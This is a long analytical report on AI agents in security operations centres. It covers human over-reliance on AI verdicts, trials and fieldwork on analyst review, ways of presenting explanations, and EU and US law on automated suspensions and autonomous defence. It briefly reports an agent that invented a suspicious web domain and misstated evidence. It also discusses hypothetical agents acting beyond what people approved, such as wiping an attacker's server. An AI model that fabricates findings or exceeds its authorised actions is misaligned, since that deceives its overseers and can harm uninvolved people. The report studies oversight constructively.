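Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully, and the evidence was much weaker for experts doing realistic tasks. Training may also reduce the bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy had about 61% lower odds of following wrong AI advice on easy identification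 tasks than the general public.

SOC staff still worry about over-reliance, which got the highest risk rating in almost all of the 25 interviews in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One manager said that when the model works well, people skip a review, then another, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing.

### The trial behind "three times as many missed attacks"

In October 2026, Antipov reported that analysts who received a "safe" verdict from an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without advice. The figure most likely comes from Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), a randomised trial at Microsoft.

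Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and had each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's phishing agent and could open a short explanation. The other 59 got the emails in an order based on the agent's verdicts but didn't know AI was involved.

The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted mistakes. Each queue contained one real attack marked "not malicious" and one harmless email marked "malicious". The explanations for these false verdicts were believable. For example, an attack that imitated a Microsoft 365 message came with the explanation for a genuine one. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that "malicious" was right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" about 95%.

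| Email and verdict | Analysts' errors without AI | Analysts' errors with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly called malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Attack, wrongly called not malicious | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless, correctly called not malicious | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | 48% | 54% |

The "three times" is presumably 46% divided by 17%, or 2.7. Each analyst saw only one attack with a false all-clear, so the comparison is based on roughly 26 misses among 56 people and 9 among 52. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ratio isn't precise.

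Analysts spotted false "malicious" verdicts about as well as the control group, but were much worse at spotting false "not malicious" ones. This gives some support to the view of most interviewees in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, who wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. But false alarms also use up the time people need for checking.

The agent's advice was still useful on average because it reduced analysts' total mistakes. In each queue, the agent called 20 emails "not malicious", and 19 of them were harmless. For these 20 emails, the error rates imply that false alarms fell from about 6.7 per analyst without AI to 2.7 with it, while missed attacks, which can let an intruder in, rose from 0.17 to 0.46.

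Bono concludes that there is little benefit in having analysts read the emails the agent has cleared, and Microsoft's product closes them automatically. I think reading some of them could still be worthwhile. Suppose the agent flags 80 of 100 attacks. Analysts confirm 88% of those, or about 70. If they also read the cleared emails, they would catch 54% of the other 20, or about 11 more. Finding those 11 would take a lot of reading, but a SOC might consider it worthwhile for emails sent to senior staff or the finance department.

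The trial can't establish whether the explanations helped, because no group saw the verdicts without them. Believable but false explanations may have made the wrong verdicts more persuasive, or analysts may not have opened the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants did not read every explanation in detail, contrary to what the researchers had assumed.

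### What analysts overruled in a working SOC

People may behave differently when they have to sign the report. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The team built an agent that searches the logs and drafts a report but can't change anything. Six experienced analysts then chose to use it on 108 tickets.

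The analysts were willing to accept the agent's evidence without accepting its judgement. They used at least some of its text in 91% of tickets, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. When they rejected a recommendation, they usually kept the agent's investigation and filed the ticket with no action.

However, they mostly overruled it in one direction:

| Agent's verdict | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious |
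|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts overruled none of the agent's 38 "benign" verdicts. This fits the Microsoft trial, but the agent may have been right every time. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so the study can't show whether the analysts missed any attacks.

Local knowledge explains many of the changes. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved the same sign of a tunnel, a service that makes a computer reachable from outside the network. The analysts knew that students often set these up, but the agent didn't have that information. An intruder could use the same service, though, so routinely closing such alerts is risky.

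In 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the agent's stated uncertainty before filing the report. A later reviewer would then see a firm conclusion and not know that the agent had been unsure. The orchestration layer should therefore keep the agent's draft alongside the final version.

The analysts cared most about checking the evidence quickly. At first the agent reported its lookups as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating them by hand. Banstola and colleagues then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. Use of the agent rose from almost nothing in the first four weeks to 48% of tickets in the last four. The researchers think the screenshots caused the biggest shift, although they had also changed the report's layout, and the analysts had written their own instructions for the agent.

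A text-only model can't fabricate a screenshot that other software takes, but a genuine screenshot may be irrelevant. In one ticket, the alert linked to a known malware sample as background reading. The agent did look up the sample, but wrongly reported that it was on the computer under investigation. In another ticket, the agent invented a suspicious web domain, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it came from. Analysts sent the agent at least one follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 tickets.

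Analysts elsewhere also seem to want help understanding evidence more than reaching a verdict. Banstola and colleagues summarise an earlier study of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model. The study found that the analysts mainly wanted help interpreting technical records and improving their writing. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports that about 31% of the questions concerned the meaning of commands.

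### Three ways to present the same case

The layer could show the accountant's case to the analyst in several forms:

| Form | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Verdict with a score | "Stolen account, 92% confidence." |
| Narrative | "Someone signed in from a new country and created a forwarding rule two minutes later, which is typical of invoice fraud." |
| Linked evidence with gaps | Links to the sign-in record and the forwarding rule, followed by: "Not checked: the holiday calendar did not respond." |

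An analyst who sees the gap can check the calendar or call the accountant's manager. The score and the narrative give him no reason to do either, even if they accurately summarize what the agent found.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four forms of explanation in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each form. One form, the counterfactual, describes what would change the verdict, for example that the alert would matter less if the address weren't on a threat list.

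| Form | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Mental workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Narrative | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Score with a narrative on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The forms of explanation that increased people's trust also increased their accuracy. The narrative was the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it without questioning it. The difference between 78% and 82% may be due to chance.

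Rajhans, who works for Palo Alto Networks, calls the results preliminary because the group was small. The test also had no comparison group that worked without explanations, so it can rank the four forms but can't show that any of them is better than none. Rajhans doesn't report separate results for the cases where the AI was wrong, and those cases matter most for an approval step.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that in earlier research, explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. A link to the forwarding rule makes checking easy, whereas a paragraph about the rule still leaves the analyst to find the record.

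*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) showed people evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer. Thirteen non-experts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately with this help and took 24% less time. But the software also selected which information to show, so the improvement may have come from the selection.

The case for listing what the agent couldn't check comes mainly from research on software. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared ways of using language models to triage 1,247 alerts, including 225 attacks. With each of the five existing approaches, between 97 and 208 of the attack investigations included at least one search that returned nothing. When an investigation retrieved no records at all, the model often dismissed the attack. The study's system, AIDA, retrieved some records for every attack and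 missed only seven of the 225.

An empty search is therefore a good reason for a person to look more closely. The study improved the agent's searching but didn't test whether analysts make better decisions when they see a list of gaps. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) outlines a 40-person test of how signals about a model's reliability affect triage, but leaves the test to future work.

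### A hundred hours of review a day

Even a well-presented case takes time to check. In February 2026, Vectra AI surveyed 1,450 security practitioners, who reported an average of nearly 3,000 alerts a day, of which 63% went unhandled. Antipov points out that these figures are self-reported and that Vectra AI sells threat detection, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Microsoft's *The Agentic SOC*, also marketing material, puts the share of uninvestigated alerts at 42%, and the ViB survey put it at 28%.

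Reviewing 3,000 alerts a day at two minutes each would take 100 hours of human work. If an analyst can concentrate on reviews for six hours per shift, that would require 17 analysts every day of the week.

Two minutes per alert is also optimistic. In the university's SOC, the three analysts who used the agent most had median closing times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket. These times include interruptions, so the actual work took less time. The analysts estimated that the agent saved them 30–50% of their time, but at ten minutes per alert, 3,000 alerts would still take 500 hours. In two minutes, an analyst can read the agent's narrative but can't do much to verify it. If a person must approve every verdict, analysts may therefore approve them with very little review.

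The Microsoft trial showed that average accuracy can improve with AI while people miss more of the attacks that the agent wrongly clears. The same caution applies to a benchmark by Dropzone, which sells an AI analyst. Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t* reports that the benchmark's 148 professionals worked faster and more accurately with AI than without it.

A SOC could instead reserve human review for containment actions and cases with important gaps. Reviewing sixty such cases a day, at ten minutes each, would take ten hours. The other 2,940 alerts would close without human review, so the SOC would need another way to find the agent's mistakes among them.

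### Blind review

One remedy is for analysts to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's verdict. According to *Trusting the Tool*, research in other fields has found that this reduces over-reliance. Singh and colleagues warn that it can also lead people to ignore good advice, particularly experienced analysts who already distrust AI.

Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer doesn't fully protect it either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

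A second reviewer helps much less if both people see the same verdict. In the Microsoft trial, analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time. If two such analysts made their mistakes independently, both would miss it 21% of the time (0.46 × 0.46), compared with 17% for a single analyst without AI. Two analysts who read the same false explanation would probably make similar mistakes, so both could miss it more than 21% of the time.

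Pairing one analyst who sees the verdict with one who doesn't would lower the miss rate to 0.46 × 0.17 = 8%, again if their mistakes were independent. But between them, they would also flag about 44% of the harmless emails (1 − 0.86 × 0.65). Blind second review therefore makes most sense for a small number of serious cases. These are estimates from the trial's error rates, and Bono didn't test any pairs.

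### Planted cases, samples and override times

A SOC can test its reviewers the way Bono did, by occasionally giving them an old attack with a false "safe" verdict. The orchestration layer has to block any real action in these tests and mark them in the audit trail, so that nobody later mistakes one for an incident. The trial shows that planted cases can measure vigilance, but not that planting them regularly improves it. Measuring vigilance also takes many cases, because a team that catches 18 out of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 68% to 99%.

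To find mistakes among closed alerts, an analyst can investigate a random sample without seeing the agent's verdicts. Fifty alerts at ten minutes each would take a little over eight hours a day. If one closed alert in 1,000 is a missed attack, a daily sample of 50 would have about a 5% chance of including one, and the SOC would need about 60 days of sampling to reach a 95% chance. If the rate were one in 50, the sample would include at least one missed attack on 64% of days. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a badly failing agent, but it is unlikely to catch a particular intruder in time. Sampling would probably find more missed attacks if the SOC also took extra cases in which the agent's searches had returned nothing.

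Timing how long reviewers take to reject a planted mistake and give a valid reason would be more informative than override times or SecODD's probability that a person can step in, neither of which measures judgement. If reviewers usually need six minutes and the layer allows two, they can't be expected to stop a wrong suspension.

Neither Bono nor Banstola et al. tested sampling or override times, and Agentra's evaluation only simulated the analyst's approval. In the interviews in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, practitioners recommended many safeguards that they hadn't deployed, which suggests that a SOC shouldn't assume its safeguards are in use. At some SOCs, experienced colleagues cross-check a model's output by hand, but they may repeat the model's mistake if they read its explanation first.

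## When do records and explanations justify an action in law?

Suppose the accountant's sign-in was harmless. She was on holiday, signed in from her hotel, and created the forwarding rule so that a colleague could handle her invoices. The agent looked for her holiday request, but the calendar didn't respond. An analyst approved the suspension at 03:16 and the orchestration layer carried it out a minute later. She got the account back after three days, but by then she had missed a payment deadline and lost a bonus.

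A lawyer would split the dispute into four questions, because the company can do well on one and badly on another:

| Question | Records that help most |
|---|---|
| Did the company have the authority to act? | Ownership or contract for the system, the policy version, the rule trace |
| What reasons does the company owe her? | The text the model received, and replays of the case |
| Will a court accept the records as evidence? | Hashes, timestamps and a certificate from someone who knows the system; error rates for the agent's verdicts |
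| Who has to pay? | The approval, the owner of the permission, earlier test results, the contract with the supplier |

The answers also depend on the country. Suppose the company has staff in both the United States and the EU.

### Authority over the company's own systems

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on computer misuse, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and intentionally causing unauthorised damage by sending it commands. Damage includes making data or a system unavailable, so suspending an account could count as damage if a stranger did it. But the company administers its employees' accounts and can lock someone out, even by mistake, without breaking this law.

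The operating envelope makes little difference to whether an action is legal. If the agent acts outside it, the company has broken its own policy but still controls the account. An action inside the envelope can still be illegal if the company had no right to permit it.

The company's authority is less obvious when it doesn't own the equipment. The accountant's mailbox probably sits on a cloud provider's servers, so the company's authority comes from its contract with the provider. If she reads work email on her own phone, the company needs her permission for the agent to wipe it, which she may have given in the terms she accepted when she connected the phone.

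A second US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, expressly permits some defensive work. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a private company may monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and another company's systems with that company's written consent. Similar rules apply to "defensive measures". A security firm that runs an agent for a client should keep the client's written consent with the policy.

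Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* describes the 2015 Act as a safe harbour from civil liability. The protection covers monitoring systems and sharing threat information, but not operating a defensive measure. It might therefore help the company if the accountant sued over the search of her sign-in records, but not if she sued over the suspension.

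The Act is also close to expiring. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since passed several short extensions, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. The latest lasts until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to continue through 2035. If the Act lapsed again, the company could still suspend its own accounts, but it would have less protection when it monitored systems or shared intelligence.

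In the EU, the company needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as well as control of the account, because the agent processes the accountant's personal data. Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but only for processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate. The company could probably justify a search of her sign-ins and mailbox rules, but it would be harder to justify an agent that read all her private messages when the rules alone would have been enough.

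### Authority over someone else's systems

Suppose the thief was real and had copied her invoices to a rented server. The agent finds the server's password in the thief's software and could log in and delete the files. Doing so would normally be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, however strong the evidence. The Act exempts authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies but has no exception for victims who retaliate.

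The 2015 Act doesn't help either, because it excludes from "defensive measures" anything that destroys, substantially harms or gives unauthorised access to systems the operator doesn't own, unless their owner has consented (U.S. Code, 2024). The exclusion is sensible, since the server may belong to a hosting company with hundreds of other customers, or to a hospital that the thief also hacked.

Even a perfect audit trail showing that the server held the stolen invoices wouldn't give the company permission to act on that server, though it might lead a prosecutor to be lenient or help the police obtain a warrant. Blocking the server's address at the company's own firewall doesn't need that permission, because it changes only the company's equipment. A decoy invoice that reports its location when opened falls between these cases, because it makes the thief's computer do something. The simplest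 safeguard is to leave actions on other people's systems out of the action catalogue.

Japan allows some of these actions, but only by the state. Its active cyber defence legislation, passed in May 2025, lets specially designated police officers, and in some serious cases the Self-Defense Forces, access and disable servers used in attacks. They normally need approval from an independent commission first, but if there is no time to get it, they can act and notify the commission afterwards. For a server abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister.

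The legislation doesn't let companies disable the server, but a Japanese company's agent can pass its evidence to the police. Even the police need approval from someone outside their organisation to disable it, which is a stricter check than approval by an analyst in the same SOC.

### When an automated decision gives someone extra rights

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

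Whether Article 22 covers the suspension depends first on its effects. A ten-minute interruption at night would hardly count, but three days without access and a lost bonus might, although a court could disagree.

Whether Article 22 applies also depends on what the analyst did. EU guidelines require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the limited human involvement in Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud was little more than symbolic. If the accountant's analyst clicked "approve" after four seconds, his name in the audit trail may not be enough to take the decision outside Article 22.

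The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a similarly broad view in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, about a German credit agency. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to offer someone a contract. By analogy, an agent's verdict could count as the decision if analysts almost always follow it. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts overruled some "malicious" verdicts, and a SOC could use figures on how often this happens to show that its reviewers do disagree with the agent.

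The company therefore needs to record how long the analyst looked at the case, what he opened, and how often he and his colleagues reject proposals.

Even if a person made the decision, the accountant can request a copy of her personal data. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the CJEU held that people can normally learn when and why someone consulted their data, but not which employee did so. She could probably find out that the agent searched her mailbox at 03:14 to investigate a sign-in, without learning the analyst's name.

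### What counts as a meaningful explanation

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The leading ruling on what this means is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed the rest was a trade secret.

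An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should give her the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted it to disclose other scores from the year around hers so that she could check its answer.

The CJEU instead focused on whether she could understand the decision. It ruled that the company has to explain, in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so that she can see which data it used and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficiently concise and intelligible, the court held. It added that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

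A company can't refuse to give an explanation on the grounds that its system is too complex. If it claims trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's rights and may let the person see only part of the information.

For the accountant, a suitable explanation might read:

> We suspended your account because you signed in at night from a country you had not used before, and someone had just created a rule forwarding your invoices. Our software tried to check your holiday request, but the calendar did not respond. The foreign sign-in mattered most. Without it, the software would probably not have proposed suspending your account.

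This is much simpler than the attributions and causal graphs that researchers have proposed, but the company still has to know that it is true. The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible explanation is not enough. If the agent wrote that the forwarding rule was decisive, but replays showed that the foreign address mattered far more, the company couldn't honestly repeat the agent's reason.

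In Dun & Bradstreet, the Austrian court thought the information the woman received suggested that her credit was good, although the phone company had been told it was bad. The CJEU ruled that if this was right, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the result it gave the phone company.

The CJEU ruled on a scoring formula that its owner could inspect, not on a language model whose decisions even its developers can only partly explain. A court might accept a tested statement about which evidence changed the outcome, since that resembles the "different data" explanation the CJEU suggested. But complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining a decision, so a company that can't provide even such a statement may be in breach. This is a good reason to use a readable scorecard for suspensions, which affect people directly, even if a language model gathers the evidence.

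### The EU AI Act and its exception for cybersecurity

The EU AI Act adds stricter duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires them to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by certain decisions can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

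The EU's amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as machinery. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so in practice it will probably be delayed too.

Many security agents may not count as high-risk. One high-risk category covers AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that only detects intruders in a power company's network should fall outside this category, but one that also balances the electricity supply may not. A recital helps courts interpret a law but isn't binding on its own, so the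 limits of the exclusion remain somewhat uncertain.

The exclusion also applies only to that category. Another category covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An agent that looks for stolen passwords probably isn't intended for this, but one that scores employees on how likely they are to leak documents might be. If the accountant's manager starts using the agent's alerts in her annual review, the company could turn a security tool into a high-risk one. The SOC should therefore record the agent's intended purpose and who may use its findings.

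Even if an agent counted as a safety component of critical infrastructure, the people it affected would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, which excludes that category. They would have to rely on the GDPR.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

A company may have to report a serious incident long before it understands what its agent did. Two EU laws set most of the relevant deadlines. NIS2 covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers financial firms:

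| Report | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Fuller report | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of the first warning |
| Final report | Within a month of the fuller report | Within a month of the fuller report |

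One mistaken suspension wouldn't meet either threshold. But NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data and services, so an incident doesn't need an attacker. If an agent wrongly revoked every nurse's password and a hospital had to cancel operations, the hospital might have to report the agent's action as a significant incident.

NIS2 and DORA don't settle when the deadline starts. Suppose an agent identifies a major intrusion at 03:14 on Saturday, but nobody reads its report until 09:00 on Monday. The company might argue that it only became aware on Monday. A regulator could reply that a company that trusts the agent to isolate servers should also trust it to wake someone up. It would be safer to treat the agent's report as the start and have the layer call a person immediately. The audit trail should include both times.

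In its first warning under NIS2, the company must also state whether the incident may have effects in other countries. It can assess this quickly only if the orchestration layer records who else depends on each system.

### Electronic records in a US court

If the accountant sues in a US federal court, the company first has to show that its records are authentic, meaning they are what it says they are. Two rules from 2017 make this fairly easy by letting a qualified person certify the records in writing instead of testifying. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* explains that Rule 902(13) covers records produced by an electronic process, such as the entry log of a security system, and Rule 902(14) covers digital copies of data from a device.

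For the suspension, an engineer could certify that the account system automatically logs each change and that its clock was accurate. Another could certify that the copy given to the court has the same hash as the original. Tamper-evident logs help with this. In the EU, a qualified electronic timestamp, which an accredited provider issues, similarly creates a presumption that the date and time are accurate.

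The agent's verdict is harder to use. If the log contains the line "stolen account, 92% confidence", a certificate can establish that the agent produced that line at 03:15, but not that the account was probably stolen. The federal judges' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules makes the same distinction. Its chair, Furman (2026), writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 902(13) "covers authenticity, but does not assure reliability".

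If an expert witness relies on the agent's verdict, Rule 702 already requires reliable methods and sufficient data. But the rule doesn't clearly apply when someone who merely pressed a button presents an AI system's output. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees the same gap and notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. He proposes a solution based on hearsay law, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee thinks hearsay law probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

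The committee's own solution was a new Rule 707, which would apply the standards for expert testimony to AI output offered without an expert. Most commentators found the first draft too broad because it covered all "machine-generated" evidence. The revised draft covers only AI output and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it.

Under the draft's explanatory note, Furman reports, a judge should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain. The party offering the output can overcome this, but would need an expert to describe how developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The judge should also consider whether the studies resemble the case, what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

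The requirement that the tests resemble the case could be decisive. Suppose the agent proposed 300 suspensions last year and 12 were wrong, an error rate of 4%. If 40 of the 300 involved travelling employees, and 10 of the 12 mistakes were among those 40, the error rate for people like the accountant would be 25%. The overall rate of 4% would then be poor evidence in her case.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was over three years from taking effect. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, judges have to apply the existing rules, and the outcome may depend on whether the company calls an expert.

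The company knows that the verdict was wrong, but its case may not depend on the verdict being right. It would show the court the "92% confidence" to establish what the analyst saw at 03:16, and so whether approving the suspension was reasonable. For that purpose, the record's authenticity matters far more than the model's reliability. But the accountant's lawyer could then ask why anyone had told the analyst to trust that number.

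### Who has to pay

The accountant's claim is mainly against her employer. The agent can't be liable because it has no legal personality. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed. The analyst may face questions at work, but he acted for the company.

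Under Article 82 of the GDPR, she can claim compensation for financial and other harm if she shows an infringement, actual harm and a causal link between them. A mistaken suspension therefore doesn't automatically entitle her to payment. The company escapes liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm, which would be difficult when it chose the agent, wrote the policy and ran the calendar that failed. In the United States, her claim would depend more on her employment contract and state law.

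The company could try to recover the money from the agent's supplier, but supply contracts often limit what a supplier has to pay. The new EU Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It wouldn't help her much, because it compensates people for injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, not for a lost bonus.

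To divide responsibility between the company and its supplier, a court would need to know what each controlled. The supplier may be at fault if the model misread a clear holiday record, but if the model never received the record, the problem was probably the company's connection to the calendar. A saved copy of the model's input would show whether it received the record, and without that copy the company and the supplier could each blame the other.

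Article 20 of NIS2 requires an organisation's management to approve and oversee its cybersecurity measures, and member states must ensure that managers can be held liable for infringements. Meeting the conditions of SecODD's proposed safe harbour might help managers show that they took care, but the safe harbour isn't law.

### Authority that moves from approval to design

So far a person has approved the action. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when a system can be safe only if it acts faster than people can judge or authorise the action. In their view, people then exercise authority when they design the system, instead of approving actions as they arise. They decide in advance what the system may do, and afterwards review what it did.

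The main example is an electrical substation, which changes the voltage of power and directs it onward. An agent watches the substation's control network and sees what look like malicious commands to the protection relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when there is a fault. Within milliseconds it isolates part of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside addresses and sets up decoys. It needs a person's permission to change the relays' settings or operate physical switches.

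These actions could prevent a blackout, but they could also disrupt a neighbouring grid, perhaps in another country, before anyone there is warned. If the neighbour gets its load readings through one of the addresses the agent blocked, its operators can no longer see how much power is crossing the border. They can't tell whether the cause is an attack, a fault or somebody else's defence, and a government might interpret the disruption as hostile.

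Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that several common assumptions fail when an action is automatic. On their account, nobody made a decision at the moment of action or had time to warn others, people can understand what happened only from the records, and the effects may cross borders. They propose an "autonomy envelope", which resembles an operating envelope but also limits how long an automatic action can last and defines a safe state for when sensors fail or confidence is lost.

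Under a second rule, the agent must involve a person and limit what it does if it has acted alone for too long, if its confidence is too low, or if the risk or the effect on others is too high. The operator sets a limit for each of the four. For illustration, take limits of 15 minutes, 0.90, 0.30 and 0:

| Proposed action | Time | Confidence | Risk | Effect on others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
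| Isolate part of its own network | 1 minute | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0 | Runs |
| Block an address that a neighbour relies on | 1 minute | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.4 | Escalates |

Escalating the second action to a person can't be the whole answer, because the argument assumes there is no time to ask one. Yazdinejad and colleagues therefore let the system switch to a mode with less authority. But doing less may allow the attack to spread, so somebody still has to decide in advance which harm to risk. The agent also can't work out in milliseconds who depends on an address, so the operator would have to work with its neighbours beforehand to list those who do.

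This makes their proposal for cross-border agreements the most useful part. Neighbouring operators would agree on acceptable automatic actions, notifications and shared audit standards before an incident. Such an agreement can provide consent that the agent has no time to request. Consent also matters under US law, because an action on an operator's own network doesn't count as a defensive measure under the 2015 Act if it substantially harms someone else's system without consent. The action may still be legal, but the operator can't use the Act to justify it.

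The claim that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent goes too far. A state's responsibility under international law often depends on whose conduct it was and which duty it breached, and doesn't always require intent. A private grid operator's mistake usually isn't the state's act. The affected country may still struggle to learn quickly whose action it was, so fast notification would help either way.

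### How far the argument holds

Authority by design is fairly ordinary for machines on an organisation's own network. Protection relays have long disconnected faulty power lines without human approval, and the operator is responsible for how its engineers set them. Yazdinejad and colleagues acknowledge that fully agentic defence is still mostly conceptual and that real substations tightly limit automatic actions. Their scenario is a thought experiment and includes no measurements.

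Few security decisions need to be that fast. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, expect defenders to face attacks that advance as fast as a language model writes, which usually means seconds or minutes. AgentSOC's language model took most of half a second to assess one case, so it would be too slow for the substation. A response within milliseconds has to come from simpler models or fixed rules, which are also easier to test and explain. In the accountant's case, the company could have ended her open sessions immediately and taken five minutes to decide on the suspension.

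The argument is weakest where an action affects a person. If a manager approves a policy in January and the agent suspends the accountant in December without asking anyone, the January approval may give the company internal authority, but it probably doesn't count as human involvement in the decision about her. Relying on policies approved in advance could therefore bring more suspensions under Article 22 and require the company to give more explanations.

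A company also can't use a policy to authorize an agent to do what the company itself may not lawfully do. In *Katko v. Briney* (Iowa Supreme Court, 1971), the owners of an empty farmhouse had set up a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door. It badly injured a man who had broken in to steal old bottles. The owners had to pay him damages because they couldn't lawfully have shot him for this if they had been there themselves. The case concerned physical injury, but the reasoning also applies to an agent that wipes a thief's server. If the company had no right to wipe the server by hand, a flawless log of the agent's actions would mainly help to prove what the company did.

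Good records can do much more when an organisation acts within its authority. To judge whether the company took reasonable care, a court can ask whether it tested the agent on similar cases, limited what the agent could do, gave the analyst enough time and evidence, and corrected the mistake quickly. Records can establish all of these even if the model's judgement stays opaque. The court doesn't need to know why the model gave so much weight to a foreign address.

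The same records can also count against the company. The accountant's lawyer would find that the calendar didn't respond, that the layer had this information at 03:14, and that it still offered the analyst a full suspension when ending the accountant's sessions and asking for a second login factor might have been enough. The company would find this very hard to deny if the audit trail were sound.
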